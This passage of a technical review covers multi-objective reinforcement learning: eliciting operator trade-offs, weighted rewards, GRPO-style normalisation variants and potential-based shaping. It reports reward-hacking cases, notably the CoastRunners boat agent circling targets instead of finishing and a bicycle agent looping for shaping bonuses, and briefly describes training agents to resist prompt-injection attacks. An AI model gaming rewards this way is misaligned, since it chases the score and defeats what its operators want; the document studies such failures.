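The teacher in the experiments was a script that picked the clip with the higher true weighted return. For comparison, Mu and colleagues ran envelope Q-learning on the true rewards. They measured expected utility (the average weighted return over randomly drawn weights) and hypervolume (the size of the region of objective space that the policies dominate, measured from a fixed bad point).

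In a submarine treasure hunt, the learned and true rewards led to similar expected utility. In a game with six nutritional objectives, the learned rewards matched the true ones on expected utility and led to higher hypervolume. They led to lower hypervolume in a gold-and-gem collecting game where rewards are rare. In an energy storage task they led to higher expected utility and equal hypervolume, and on a simulated highway they led to higher scores on both.

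The learned rewards probably beat the true ones because envelope Q-learning handled the true rewards badly. The script derived every answer from the true rewards, so its answers could not add information. On the highway, envelope Q-learning's performance fell sharply partway through training and recovered slowly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues later ran the reward-learning method in two other simulated environments, where it reached about 87% and 99% of the hypervolume obtained with the true rewards.

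A person would probably struggle to replace the script, because each round requires 3,000 judgements. In an experiment by Zintgraf and colleagues, people compared about 15 pairs of job offers a minute, and at that pace one round would take more than three hours. The questions are also strange, such as "If deliveries counted for 0.7 and safety for 0.3, which of these shifts would be better?" Someone who can answer that already knows how to apply weights. The method therefore helps when the reward functions are missing, but it doesn't reveal which weights the user wants.

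### Letting people decline to choose

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, object to putting this burden on people. Their questions mention no weights, and people can give one of four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Most earlier methods discard a pair when the person can't decide, even though hesitation is informative if the person hesitates because each option is better at something. Drago and colleagues also cite behavioural experiments in which people postponed choosing more often when the options conflicted, and chose more consistently when they were allowed to postpone.

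Their model extends Bradley-Terry. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the amounts by which option A exceeds option B on each. Every answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A is better | (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| B is better | −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ\|δ₁ − δ₂\|/√2 + β |

The numbers α, β and γ describe how readily this person gives the last two answers. The fast route scores 4 higher than the middle route on deliveries and 3 lower on safety, so with α = γ = 0.5 and β = 0, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 75%. The probability drops to 17% when the middle route is compared with a route worth (5, 3), which is worse than the middle route on both objectives.

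The main results describe what can be learned from an unlimited number of such answers. With two objectives, the answers determine both reward functions except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards predict the same answers, but the sum of the objectives is still determined, so the policy that is best under equal weights can be found. For other weights, the guarantees are weaker with three objectives, and Drago and colleagues call them vacuous with more than three. They also prove that no model meeting their basic requirements has a convex (bowl-shaped) training loss, so fitting may stop at a poor solution.

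Mu and colleagues supply the information missing here by stating the weights in each question. The answers can then identify the objectives, but the questions are harder for people to answer than the other method's. Neither method settles the trade-off. If an operator firmly prefers middle to fast despite the conflict, the four-answer model treats that answer as rare, and someone still has to choose among the policies it leads to.

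### Choosing the next question

When the reward functions are known and only the weights are missing, the operator has to answer far fewer questions. Suppose the courier's operator does think in weighted sums. Asking the operator to choose between fast and careful shows whether w is above or below 0.5. If it is below, asking whether three extra deliveries outweigh one point of safety splits the remaining range at 0.25. Ten error-free answers narrow w to an interval about 0.001 wide. But if w is below 0.5, the first answer is enough to choose among the three actual routes, because careful is best for all such weights.

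With more objectives, the weights that fit the answers so far form a many-sided region. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes an earlier technique that picks each question to cut this region near its centre, across its longest direction. The paper assumes that every answer is correct, which is risky for any method that permanently discards regions. If the operator's true weight is 0.45 and a mistaken first answer rules it out, no later question can bring it back.

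Probabilistic methods only make such weights less likely. Merker and colleagues keep a sample of plausible weights and ask the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most. They start from demonstrations, keep what the demonstrations show about well-taught objectives, and reset the robot's beliefs about neglected ones. The robot can also tell the user which objective it is unsure about.

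In the user study, 12 people answered 10 questions per task about a robot arm that carries coffee and has four objectives. Resetting the beliefs and explaining the question each improved the learned reward, and doing both helped more than their separate effects would suggest. But the researchers had assigned the trade-off that participants applied, so the study does not show that the method can find the trade-offs people themselves want.

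The explanations have a serious drawback for learning trade-offs. If people look only at the distance to the bystander, their answers give no information about how they weigh that distance against keeping the mug upright. In simulations with one neglected objective, results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named objective over the others.

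Zintgraf and colleagues tested their method with Amsterdam's traffic department. They simulated 256 ways of running the signals in a busy area, scored each on 11 objectives, and removed the dominated ones, which left 75. Their program models the user's utility as a flexible curve instead of a weighted sum, so it can also represent a preference for the courier's middle route. It shows only achievable options and picks each new one for its chance of beating the current favourite. Two traffic experts used it until they were satisfied. They needed 22 and 20 questions when comparing pairs, and 8 and 12 when inserting each new option into a ranking. Both preferred ranking, which led them to the same option, while pairwise comparison led them to different ones. This is encouraging but weak evidence for ranking, because there were only two experts and no record of their true preferences.

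The number of questions needed depends mostly on how much is already known. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) used at most 10 questions to personalise text answers about food and 20 to personalise images, and it outperformed simpler methods with human users too. By contrast, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that a reward model trained on one user's answers alone needs more than 500 comparisons. A better display can help people give preferences faster. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time when they could compare groups of behaviours instead of pairs.

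### Mistakes and disagreements

Bradley-Terry handles random slips well, particularly between nearly equal options, but it does not handle inattention. An operator may care most about safety but overlook near misses in a video while the delivery count is easy to see. The fitted weights will then favour deliveries, and more such answers will only make the error look more certain. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when attention varies between questions, a Bradley-Terry fit can even reverse a person's true ranking. An even split of answers may mean that people are indifferent or that they missed an important difference, and the second is especially worrying for safety.

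When several people answer, some will be more reliable than others. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) estimates each rater's competence and takes it into account when learning from their answers. This makes sense when there is a right answer, but if people want different trade-offs, a rater with unusual preferences can look incompetent.

Combining the answers of people who disagree can also produce a preference that nobody holds. Suppose three operators rank the routes as follows:

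| Operator | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fast | middle | careful |
| B | middle | careful | fast |
| C | careful | fast | middle |

Each person's preferences are consistent. But two of the three prefer fast to middle, two prefer middle to careful, and two prefer careful to fast, so no scoring of the routes can match all three majorities.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues group people with similar preferences and learn a set of weights for each group, rather than one set for everyone. They ask each person which of two behaviours does better on each objective, and which they prefer overall. The program learns shared reward functions from the first kind of answer, on the assumption that people roughly agree about what "safe" means, for example. It then assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall preferences, refits the weights and repeats. In a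 firefighting simulation with 15 artificial people and five different sets of weights, it usually found four groups, whose weights matched about 97% of individual preferences on test comparisons.

Each group gets its own policy, which works well for a car that can recognise its driver. A courier robot that shares a pavement with all the groups can follow only one policy at a time, so the people responsible for it still have to decide which group's policy to use.

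## Training on a weighted sum of rewards

The most direct way to train for a chosen trade-off is to merge the rewards into one number. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a weight for each objective.
2. Whenever the agent receives its rewards, multiply each by its weight and add the results.
3. Train the agent on this total with any standard algorithm.
4. Measure how the trained agent does on each objective separately.
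5. If the balance is wrong, change the weights and train again.

Standard algorithms suffice because it makes no difference whether the program weights the rewards before or after adding them up over time:

**w**·**r**₁ + γ**w**·**r**₂ + … = **w**·(**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + …)

Here **w** is the list of weights, and **w**·**r** is the weighted sum of the rewards in **r**. The left side is the return that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises. The right side is the weighted sum of the returns on the separate objectives, which is what the operator asked for.

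### Exchange rates without promises

In practice the list of weights can get long. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained language models to write Python programs with seven rewards:

| Reward | Most it can add |
|---|---|
| Answer has the required format | 0.05 |
| Syntax is valid | 0.05 |
| Program compiles | 0.05 |
| Program runs without errors | 0.25 |
| Program passes every test | 0.60 |
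| Structure resembles a reference solution | 0.30 |
| Program passes every test and runs faster than the reference | 0.20 |

These weights set the trade-offs between the objectives, and some of them are surprising. Halving the running time adds 0.10, the same as a third of the full score for resembling the reference. A program that runs but fails a test can still score 0.70 if its structure matches the reference perfectly.

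An exchange rate between two objectives does not guarantee any particular level of either. With a deliveries weight of 0.45, the courier robot takes the careful route, which scores 5.95 against 5.05 for the fast one. If demand rises and the fast route brings in 13 deliveries instead of 10, its score rises to 6.4. A retrained robot then switches to the fast route, and the safety margin drops from 10 to 1 even though the weight is unchanged. An operator who needs a margin of at least 4 has to check the margin after every training run, or use constrained training, which adjusts the weight until the margin is met.

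### A dial that works like a switch

No weight makes the courier's middle route score highest. As the weight on deliveries increases, the robot switches only once, at 0.5, from the careful route to the fast one. An engineer who wants a compromise could therefore train a hundred robots at different weights and never discover the middle route. When the front contains more policies, there are more jumps and they are smaller, but a small change in weight can still leave the robot's behavior unchanged or change it greatly.

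The weight at which the jump happens depends on the units. If someone rescores safety from 0–10 to 0–100, the routes become fast (10, 10), middle (6, 40) and careful (1, 100). With a deliveries weight of w, fast scores 10 and careful scores 100 − 99w, so they tie at w = 10/11 (about 0.91). An operator who had set the weight to 0.6 and got the fast route now gets the careful one, although neither the routes nor the operator's wishes have changed. Dividing the safety weight by ten would restore the old behaviour, but somebody would first have to notice that the scale had changed.

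### Mixed policies and ties

If the operator lets the robot mix routes at random, the middle route is no longer on the front, so weighted sums appear to miss nothing on the front. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) examined how far this holds for problems with finitely many states and actions, where a policy may choose its action at random but depends only on the current state. They proved that the value vectors of all such policies form a *convex* set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable.

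The set of expected returns that policies can achieve is convex, so every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some choice of weights. Conversely, any policy that is optimal for strictly positive weights lies on the front. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that this set could have dents that weighted sums cannot reach.

However, training with weights for which a policy is optimal may not produce that policy. Suppose the courier's operator wants the even mixture of fast and careful, which averages (5.5, 5.5). This mixture is optimal only when the weight is exactly 0.5, where it scores 5.5. At that weight, always taking fast, always taking careful, and every other mixture of the two also score 5.5, so the training algorithm could return any of them.

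Lu, Herman and Yu think two practical problems make this worse. Most algorithms favour policies that always take the same action in the same situation, because with a single reward one of these is always optimal. Also, nobody knows in advance the exact weights at which policies tie, and even if someone did, a tiny numerical error would break the tie.

They add a bonus for randomness to the reward, which breaks the ties. For example, suppose the courier's bonus is the entropy of its route choice, a standard measure of randomness. The best policy then takes each route with a probability proportional to exp(score/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 1, a deliveries weight of 0.5 gives averages of (5.6, 5.2), and a weight of 0.6 gives (8.2, 2.6). The averages now change more gradually with the weight. But the courier takes the middle route on more than a fifth of its shifts, so its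 two averages add up to 10.8 instead of 11. The size of the bonus also has to be tuned to suit the units of the rewards.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

When developers train language models, the algorithm rescales the rewards before using them, which can change the effect of the weights. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains, the model samples an answer, and the update makes that answer more or less likely in proportion to some number. The simplest choice is the answer's reward, but this gives noisy updates, so most algorithms use the advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected.

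An older method called PPO trains a second network to estimate what to expect. GRPO saves the memory this takes by comparing answers with each other. For every prompt it samples a group of answers, adds up each answer's weighted rewards to get a total R, and computes

A = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

The model then becomes more likely to give the answers with a positive advantage and less likely to give the others.

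Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that dividing by the standard deviation can give an answer the same advantage whether it satisfies one objective or both. Suppose a prompt has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If the better answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages are the same. Liu and colleagues argue that satisfying both objectives should produce the stronger signal.

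Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward separately before adding:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of rₖ in the group) / (standard deviation of rₖ in the group)

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

A final step subtracts the average of A over the whole training batch and divides by its standard deviation, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Before that step, the advantages in the example are:

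| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, GDPO with equal weights gives every answer an advantage of zero, although they expect non-zero advantages. The three answers score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO also gives all three an advantage of zero. Under GDPO, the two normalized rewards cancel because the second reward is always 1 minus the first.

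It is not clear that giving answers with equal totals the same advantage is a defect. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that under GRPO, with the other answers held fixed, an answer's advantage depends only on its total, even when the rewards are continuous. The paper describes this as a loss of information and reports that GDPO-style normalization worked better for training models to caption images. But a weighted sum is supposed to treat equal totals as equally good. An operator who sets equal weights has decided that one reward is as good as the other. It is easier to call it a defect that GRPO treats totals of 0 and 1 the same as totals of 0 and 2, because the operator's weights imply that the second gap is larger.

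### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues first trained small language models to call software tools. The models received up to 3 points for a correct call, down to −3 for a wrong one, and 1 point for the right format. The table shows averages over five training runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test:

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Correct format, GRPO | Correct format, GDPO |
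|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

GDPO's gains may not come from fixing GRPO's repeated advantages. The correctness reward spans six points and the format reward only one, so format has little influence in GRPO at equal weights. GDPO removes that difference in scale, which alone could explain the better formatting. Dropping the division by the standard deviation from GRPO also gives a group with totals of 0 and 1 different advantages from a group with totals of 0 and 2, but when Liu and colleagues tried this on the smaller model, it never learned the format and scored 0%.

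The maths experiments avoid the difference in scale, because both rewards were yes-or-no: one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) On AIME 2024, a hard competition exam, the results were:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% correct, 91.5% too long | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% correct, 85.6% too long | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
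| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% correct, 71.3% too long | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

Every trained model gave shorter answers but lost some accuracy on this exam, and GDPO lost less than GRPO. In all 15 comparisons, across five maths tests and three models, GDPO kept more answers within the limit than GRPO. It was more accurate in 10, less accurate in 4 and equally accurate in 1.

For code, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for short programs that pass every test. GDPO raised the average pass rate on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were within a point of each other, but GDPO cut the share of overlong answers by about 3 to 4 points and the share of faulty programs by about 1 to 2.

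### When changing the weights does nothing

Liu and colleagues also tested the last step of the procedure, changing the weights and retraining. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length, expecting the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write longer and more accurate answers. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 and then 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and the share did not always rise. It rose clearly only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

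They explain that keeping an answer short is much easier than solving a competition problem. In their runs with the smallest model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps while correctness fell. A model can get nearly all of an easy reward even at a low weight, so changing the weight has little effect.

Changing the reward so that only correct answers could earn the length reward worked better for Liu and colleagues. GDPO's accuracy on AIME then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's starting point, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The weight also became useful again, since lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers. However, the new reward is no longer a weighted sum of the original two, so it represents a different trade-off, probably one closer to what most users want.

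### Which weights the model actually follows

Normalizing each reward first solves the courier's problem with units. Multiplying every safety score by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten, so neither the normalized scores nor the location of the jump changes.

But the standard deviation also depends on how the agent currently behaves. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show under some simplifying assumptions that GRPO, which adds the rewards first, follows the weights the operator chose, while GDPO follows each weight divided by the standard deviation of that reward among the answers to a prompt. Suppose the standard deviation within a group is 4 for deliveries and 0.5 for safety. With equal weights, GDPO then treats a point of safety as worth eight deliveries. If the robot's behaviour changes and safety starts to vary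 more, a point of safety becomes worth fewer deliveries.

The effect is small for yes-or-no rewards in small groups. Olaleye and colleagues note that with four answers, the standard deviation of such a reward is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four earn the same reward. The effect grows with group size. Among 16 answers, as in the maths experiments, a reward that only one answer earns has a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.52 for one that half of them earn, so GDPO gives the rarer success about twice the weight.

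The choice between GRPO and GDPO depends on where the weights came from. If they express a real exchange rate, such as one based on the monetary costs of a late delivery and an accident, GRPO's sum preserves that rate and GDPO does not. If the scores come from several reward models with arbitrary scales, there is no meaningful rate to preserve, and GDPO at least stops the reward with the largest scale from dominating.

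### Correlated rewards

When rewards are correlated, a weighted sum also counts what they have in common twice. For example, a program that does not run cannot pass its tests, so a reward for running and a reward for passing tests partly measure the same thing.

Hu and colleagues approach this through the number that GRPO divides by. The standard deviation of a total depends on how much each reward varies and on how the rewards move together, but a reward on a large scale can swamp the rest. In their example with three rewards, the variance of one accounts for 91% of the sum. Their method, CorrGRPO, keeps the top of GRPO's formula and replaces the bottom:

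A = (R − mean of R in the group) / √(sum of all correlations between the rewards)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1, so it equals 2 for two uncorrelated rewards and 4 for two perfectly correlated ones.

Within one prompt, this scales all the advantages by the same factor, so it preserves the operator's exchange rates, but it changes how much each prompt counts in training. The method gives advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 both for totals of 0 and 1 and for totals of 0 and 2, so it does not separate the two cases that motivated GDPO. Conflicting objectives can also make the advantages extremely large. If every answer in a group earns exactly one of two rewards, the rewards have a correlation of −1 and the sum under the root is zero, but with unequal weights the numerator is not zero.

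When Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes, CorrGRPO still raised the average share of problems solved by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points over GRPO. For the largest model, that share rose from 47.3% to 51.5%, but fewer of its programs ran without errors on the main test set (80.7%, down from 85.5%). For tool calling, the average gains were 1.8 to 2.7 points.

Hu and colleagues also trained agents to finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, with equal weights on the two objectives. On InjecAgent, a benchmark not used in training, attacks succeeded 5.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 8.8% to 13.9% after GRPO. On test cases from the training environment, however, the attack success rate rose slightly for two of the three models, from 0% to 1.5% and from 0.3% to 1.3%. Those two models also completed more tasks under attack, and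 a weighted sum allows gains on one objective to offset losses on the other.

Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove the double counting directly by transforming the normalized rewards to make them uncorrelated before applying the weights. However, this method can penalize a reward that the operator wanted. With weights of 1 and 0.3, it penalizes the lower-weighted reward when the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a maths experiment in which the rewards for correctness and format were nearly identical, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. In tool calling with three and four rewards, the method raised the training reward by almost 4% over GDPO but did not improve accuracy on new examples.

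### Weights that change during training

Once a model has nearly mastered an objective, the differences between its answers on that objective may be mostly noise, yet GDPO still normalizes them to the same scale as differences on other objectives. Two methods from 2026 automatically lower the weight of such objectives.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure how close each reward is to its maximum. If s is the average reward in the current batch as a fraction of its range, the new weight is

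w × (1 − s)^γ

Here γ sets how strongly mastery counts and is not the discount factor. If a model gets the format right 95% of the time and the answer right 30% of the time, equal weights and γ = 1 give correctness 14 times the weight of format.

This reweighting gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths tests, each based on a single training run. Overlong answers were more common in 10 of the 15, though their rate never exceeded 1.7%. In a second experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, average accuracy rose from 22.8% to 26.6% and average length from 333 to 459 tokens.

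*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights rewards by their *coefficient of variation* (standard deviation divided by mean). Each reward's weight is its coefficient divided by the sum of all the rewards' coefficients, recalculated for every batch. In the example above, correctness would get about 6.7 times the weight of format. Unlike methods that compare gradients, SAW needs almost no extra computation. On tool calling, adding it to GRPO and GDPO raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points.

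However, adding an arbitrary constant to a reward changes its mean and hence the weight SAW gives it, even though the constant does not change which answers are better. He and colleagues shift rewards that can be negative so that the lowest possible value is about zero, which makes the weights depend on the original lowest value.

Wang and colleagues compared several of these methods on a maths task with rewards for correctness and brevity. Average accuracy was 33.2% for GRPO, 42.6% for GDPO, 47.4% for SAW and 49.9% for their own method. The gap between the last two is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs, and both produced answers of about 855 tokens. The original model scored 47.8% but used 2,212 tokens.

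These methods make training more efficient but give the operator less control over the exchange rate. He et al. let the operator multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but the product still shifts from batch to batch. These shifts are particularly worrying when one of the objectives is safety. If a model behaves safely 99% of the time and solves half its tasks, Wang et al.'s formula with γ = 1 gives task success 50 times the weight of safety. The safety weight rises again only after safety has declined. Wang et al. acknowledge that their method does not require the model to preserve what it has already learned.

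### Conflicting gradients

All the methods described so far merge the rewards before computing the network's update. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is therefore still a form of implicit weighting, in which conflicting objectives can interfere.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, compute a separate *gradient* for each reward, which is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises that reward fastest. They then combine the two gradients in a way that depends on whether they agree:

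- If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the method reduces the influence of the longer one. When one is nine times as long as the other, the method moves the ratio part of the way from nine toward three, and further the better the two agree.
- If they conflict and the objectives have equal standing, the method removes from each gradient the part that works against the other.
- If they conflict and one objective has priority, the method leaves that objective's gradient intact and adjusts only the other.

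Fang and colleagues used ORPG to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for helpfulness and harmlessness, with one reward model for each. ORPG scored 5.59 on helpfulness and 6.90 on harmlessness, while the best competing scores were 5.17 and 6.46. Most of the gain came from balancing gradients that already agreed. Removing this balancing lowered the scores to 5.21 and 6.71, while removing the correction for conflicting gradients lowered them only to 5.56 and 6.86. ORPG corrected for conflicting gradients in only about 6.5% of updates on average. For this model and these rewards, a stronger gradient outweighing a weaker one was a bigger problem than the two gradients conflicting.

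In maths, where correctness had priority over brevity, ORPG reached 66.7% accuracy, about one point above the original model, and its answers were 19.3% shorter. GRPO and GDPO shortened the answers much more, to about 1,570 and 1,390 tokens compared with ORPG's 2,550, but their accuracy fell to 60.7% and 59.3%. These are different trade-offs, and someone who pays per token might prefer GDPO's. The maths version of ORPG compares lengths only among correct answers, much like Liu and colleagues' conditional reward, which may explain part of the difference.

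ORPG lets the operator either treat the objectives equally or give one priority, but its formula includes no weights. An operator could add them by multiplying each gradient by a weight, but when the gradients agree, the method would correct for the difference in their lengths and partly undo the weighting.

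## Adding shaping rewards without changing the trade-off

A weighted sum determines which policy is best, but it does not help the agent find that policy. Early in training, the courier robot moves at random. If it receives its scores only at the end of a route, it may never finish one and so have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add *shaping rewards*, which are extra rewards for steps that seem to lead in the right direction.

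Shaping rewards can greatly increase how often an agent succeeds. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on 12 tabletop tasks. The robots succeeded 17% of the time on average when rewarded only for completing the task, and 74% of the time with the benchmark's hand-written step-by-step rewards.

But extra rewards can also change which policy is best. Suppose an engineer wants the courier to learn the fast route sooner and adds a 3-point bonus to that route's delivery reward. The robot now trains as if fast were worth (13, 1), though it still makes only 10 deliveries. With a deliveries weight of w, fast scores 1 + 12w and careful scores 10 − 9w, so the robot switches to fast at w = 3/7 (about 0.43) instead of 0.5. An operator who had set the weight to 0.45 and got the careful route now gets the fast one, with a safety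 margin of 1.

### Agents that collect the bonus

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The point of the game is to finish the race, but players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

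In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) blame badly designed shaping for the boat's behavior, since the targets were meant to guide it around the course. But OpenAI trained the agent on the game's own score, which does not directly reward progress around the course. Better shaping would not have been enough, because the designers also needed to reward finishing.

A bicycle simulation from 1998 is a clearer example of shaping gone wrong. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a simplified version in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper of the same name. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore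 gives 2 and a step back gives −1, for a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

### Making the agent pay the bonus back

The paper behind that lecture, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, solves the problem by charging the agent for moving away as much as it earned for moving closer. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. Moving from s to the next state s′ then adds this shaping reward:

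F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the bicycle gains 3 for each step forward and loses 3 for each step back, so the detour lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before shaping.

Over a whole episode, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel. For an episode of n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

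If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does, so it changes every policy's expected return from that start by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the courier starts at a potential of 2, passes one checkpoint and finishes at 0. If the checkpoint has a potential of 5, the first shaping reward is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and the second is −5, which discounting reduces to −4.5. The total is −2. If the checkpoint has a potential of 1, the rewards after discounting are −1.1 and −0.9, which also total −2. A checkpoint with a higher potential gives the courier more reward early on but doesn't change the total.

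The potential must be zero when an episode ends, which is easy to forget when episodes stop at a time limit. If the robot is still on a road with a potential of 3 when time runs out, it keeps a bonus that a final drop to zero would have cancelled. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, suggest adding one last step into an artificial end state with zero potential.

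Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that other kinds of bonus can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a 2015 method tried to get around this limit by converting arbitrary bonuses into a potential-based form, but a 2022 paper showed that the conversion could still change the best policy. The 2022 paper proposed shrinking the bonus during training until it had no effect.

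Potentials act as a first guess about how good each state is. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several standard algorithms, an agent that adds the potentials to its initial value estimates makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. Good potentials therefore save learning time, but the agent needs time to correct bad ones.

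### Shaping several objectives

With several objectives, the designer can give each its own potential. Mannion and colleagues show that the same cancellation then happens separately for each objective:

V′(π) = V(π) − **Φ**(s₀)

Here V(π) is the policy's original value vector, V′(π) is its value vector with shaping, and **Φ**(s₀) is the list of starting potentials. Shaping shifts every policy's value vector by the same amount in the same direction. If one policy dominated another before, it still does, so the same policies make up the Pareto front, with different values. The result also holds if the designer first combines the objectives into a weighted sum and then shapes that sum.

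Mannion and colleagues tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine trades travel time against the value of the treasure it finds. The front has ten policies, one per treasure. The researchers trained agents at 100 different weights without shaping, with a helpful potential, and with a misleading one that drew the submarine away from the treasures. In a version of the game whose front has no dents, the agents found all ten policies in all three conditions. The helpful potential sped up learning and the misleading one slowed it.

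In the original game, which has a dented front, the agents settled on the same two policies in every case, going to the nearest treasure and going to the most valuable one. The helpful potential led them to try more of the other policies during training, but not to keep them. Shaping therefore cannot make an agent that maximizes a weighted sum choose the courier's middle route.

The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together. Mannion and colleagues also studied a group of power generators, each with its own learning agent, that had to balance fuel cost against emissions. Potential-based shaping does not change which joint policies are on the front, but it can change which one the agents settle on. Shaping could therefore change the balance a fleet of courier robots reaches between deliveries and safety.

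### Thresholds have to move too

Suppose the courier's starting potential is 2 on safety and 0 on deliveries. Every safety return then falls by 2:

| Route | Real returns | Shaped returns | Shaped score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 4.5 |
| Middle | (6, 4) | (6, 2) | 4 |
| Careful | (1, 10) | (1, 8) | 4.5 |

Weighted choices stay the same because all three scores fall by the same amount. The switching weight is still 0.5, whereas changing the scale of the safety score would have moved it. But a rule of "safety at least 4", applied to the shaped returns, now rules out the middle route, so the robot takes the careful route and makes 1 delivery instead of 6. To allow the middle route again, the operator has to lower the threshold to 2.

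In this example the mistake reduces deliveries, but with a negative potential it can make the robot less safe. Designers often set the potential to minus the distance from the goal, so it is negative at the start and shaping raises every return. If the starting potential on safety is −3, the fast route's margin appears to be 4 when it is really 1. The route then passes the threshold, and the robot chooses it because it allows more deliveries.

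Nonlinear utility functions can have the same problem. If the utility is the weaker of the two scores, the middle route is still chosen with a starting potential of 2 on safety. With a starting potential of 4, the shaped returns are (10, −3), (6, 0) and (1, 6), and the careful route is chosen instead. The Chebyshev rule also switches to the careful route at that potential if the operator has fixed the ideal point at (10, 10). If the ideal point is computed from the shaped returns, it shifts with them and the choice stays the same. Strict priorities also keep the same choice, because they only compare routes with each other.

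The remedy is to add the starting potential back before applying a threshold or utility function. The amount may differ between shifts that start in different places. The correction works even when the operator scores each shift separately, because the shaping rewards cancel on every run, not just on average. They do not cancel halfway through a run, so an agent that bases its decisions on the safety it has collected so far must keep a total of the real rewards.

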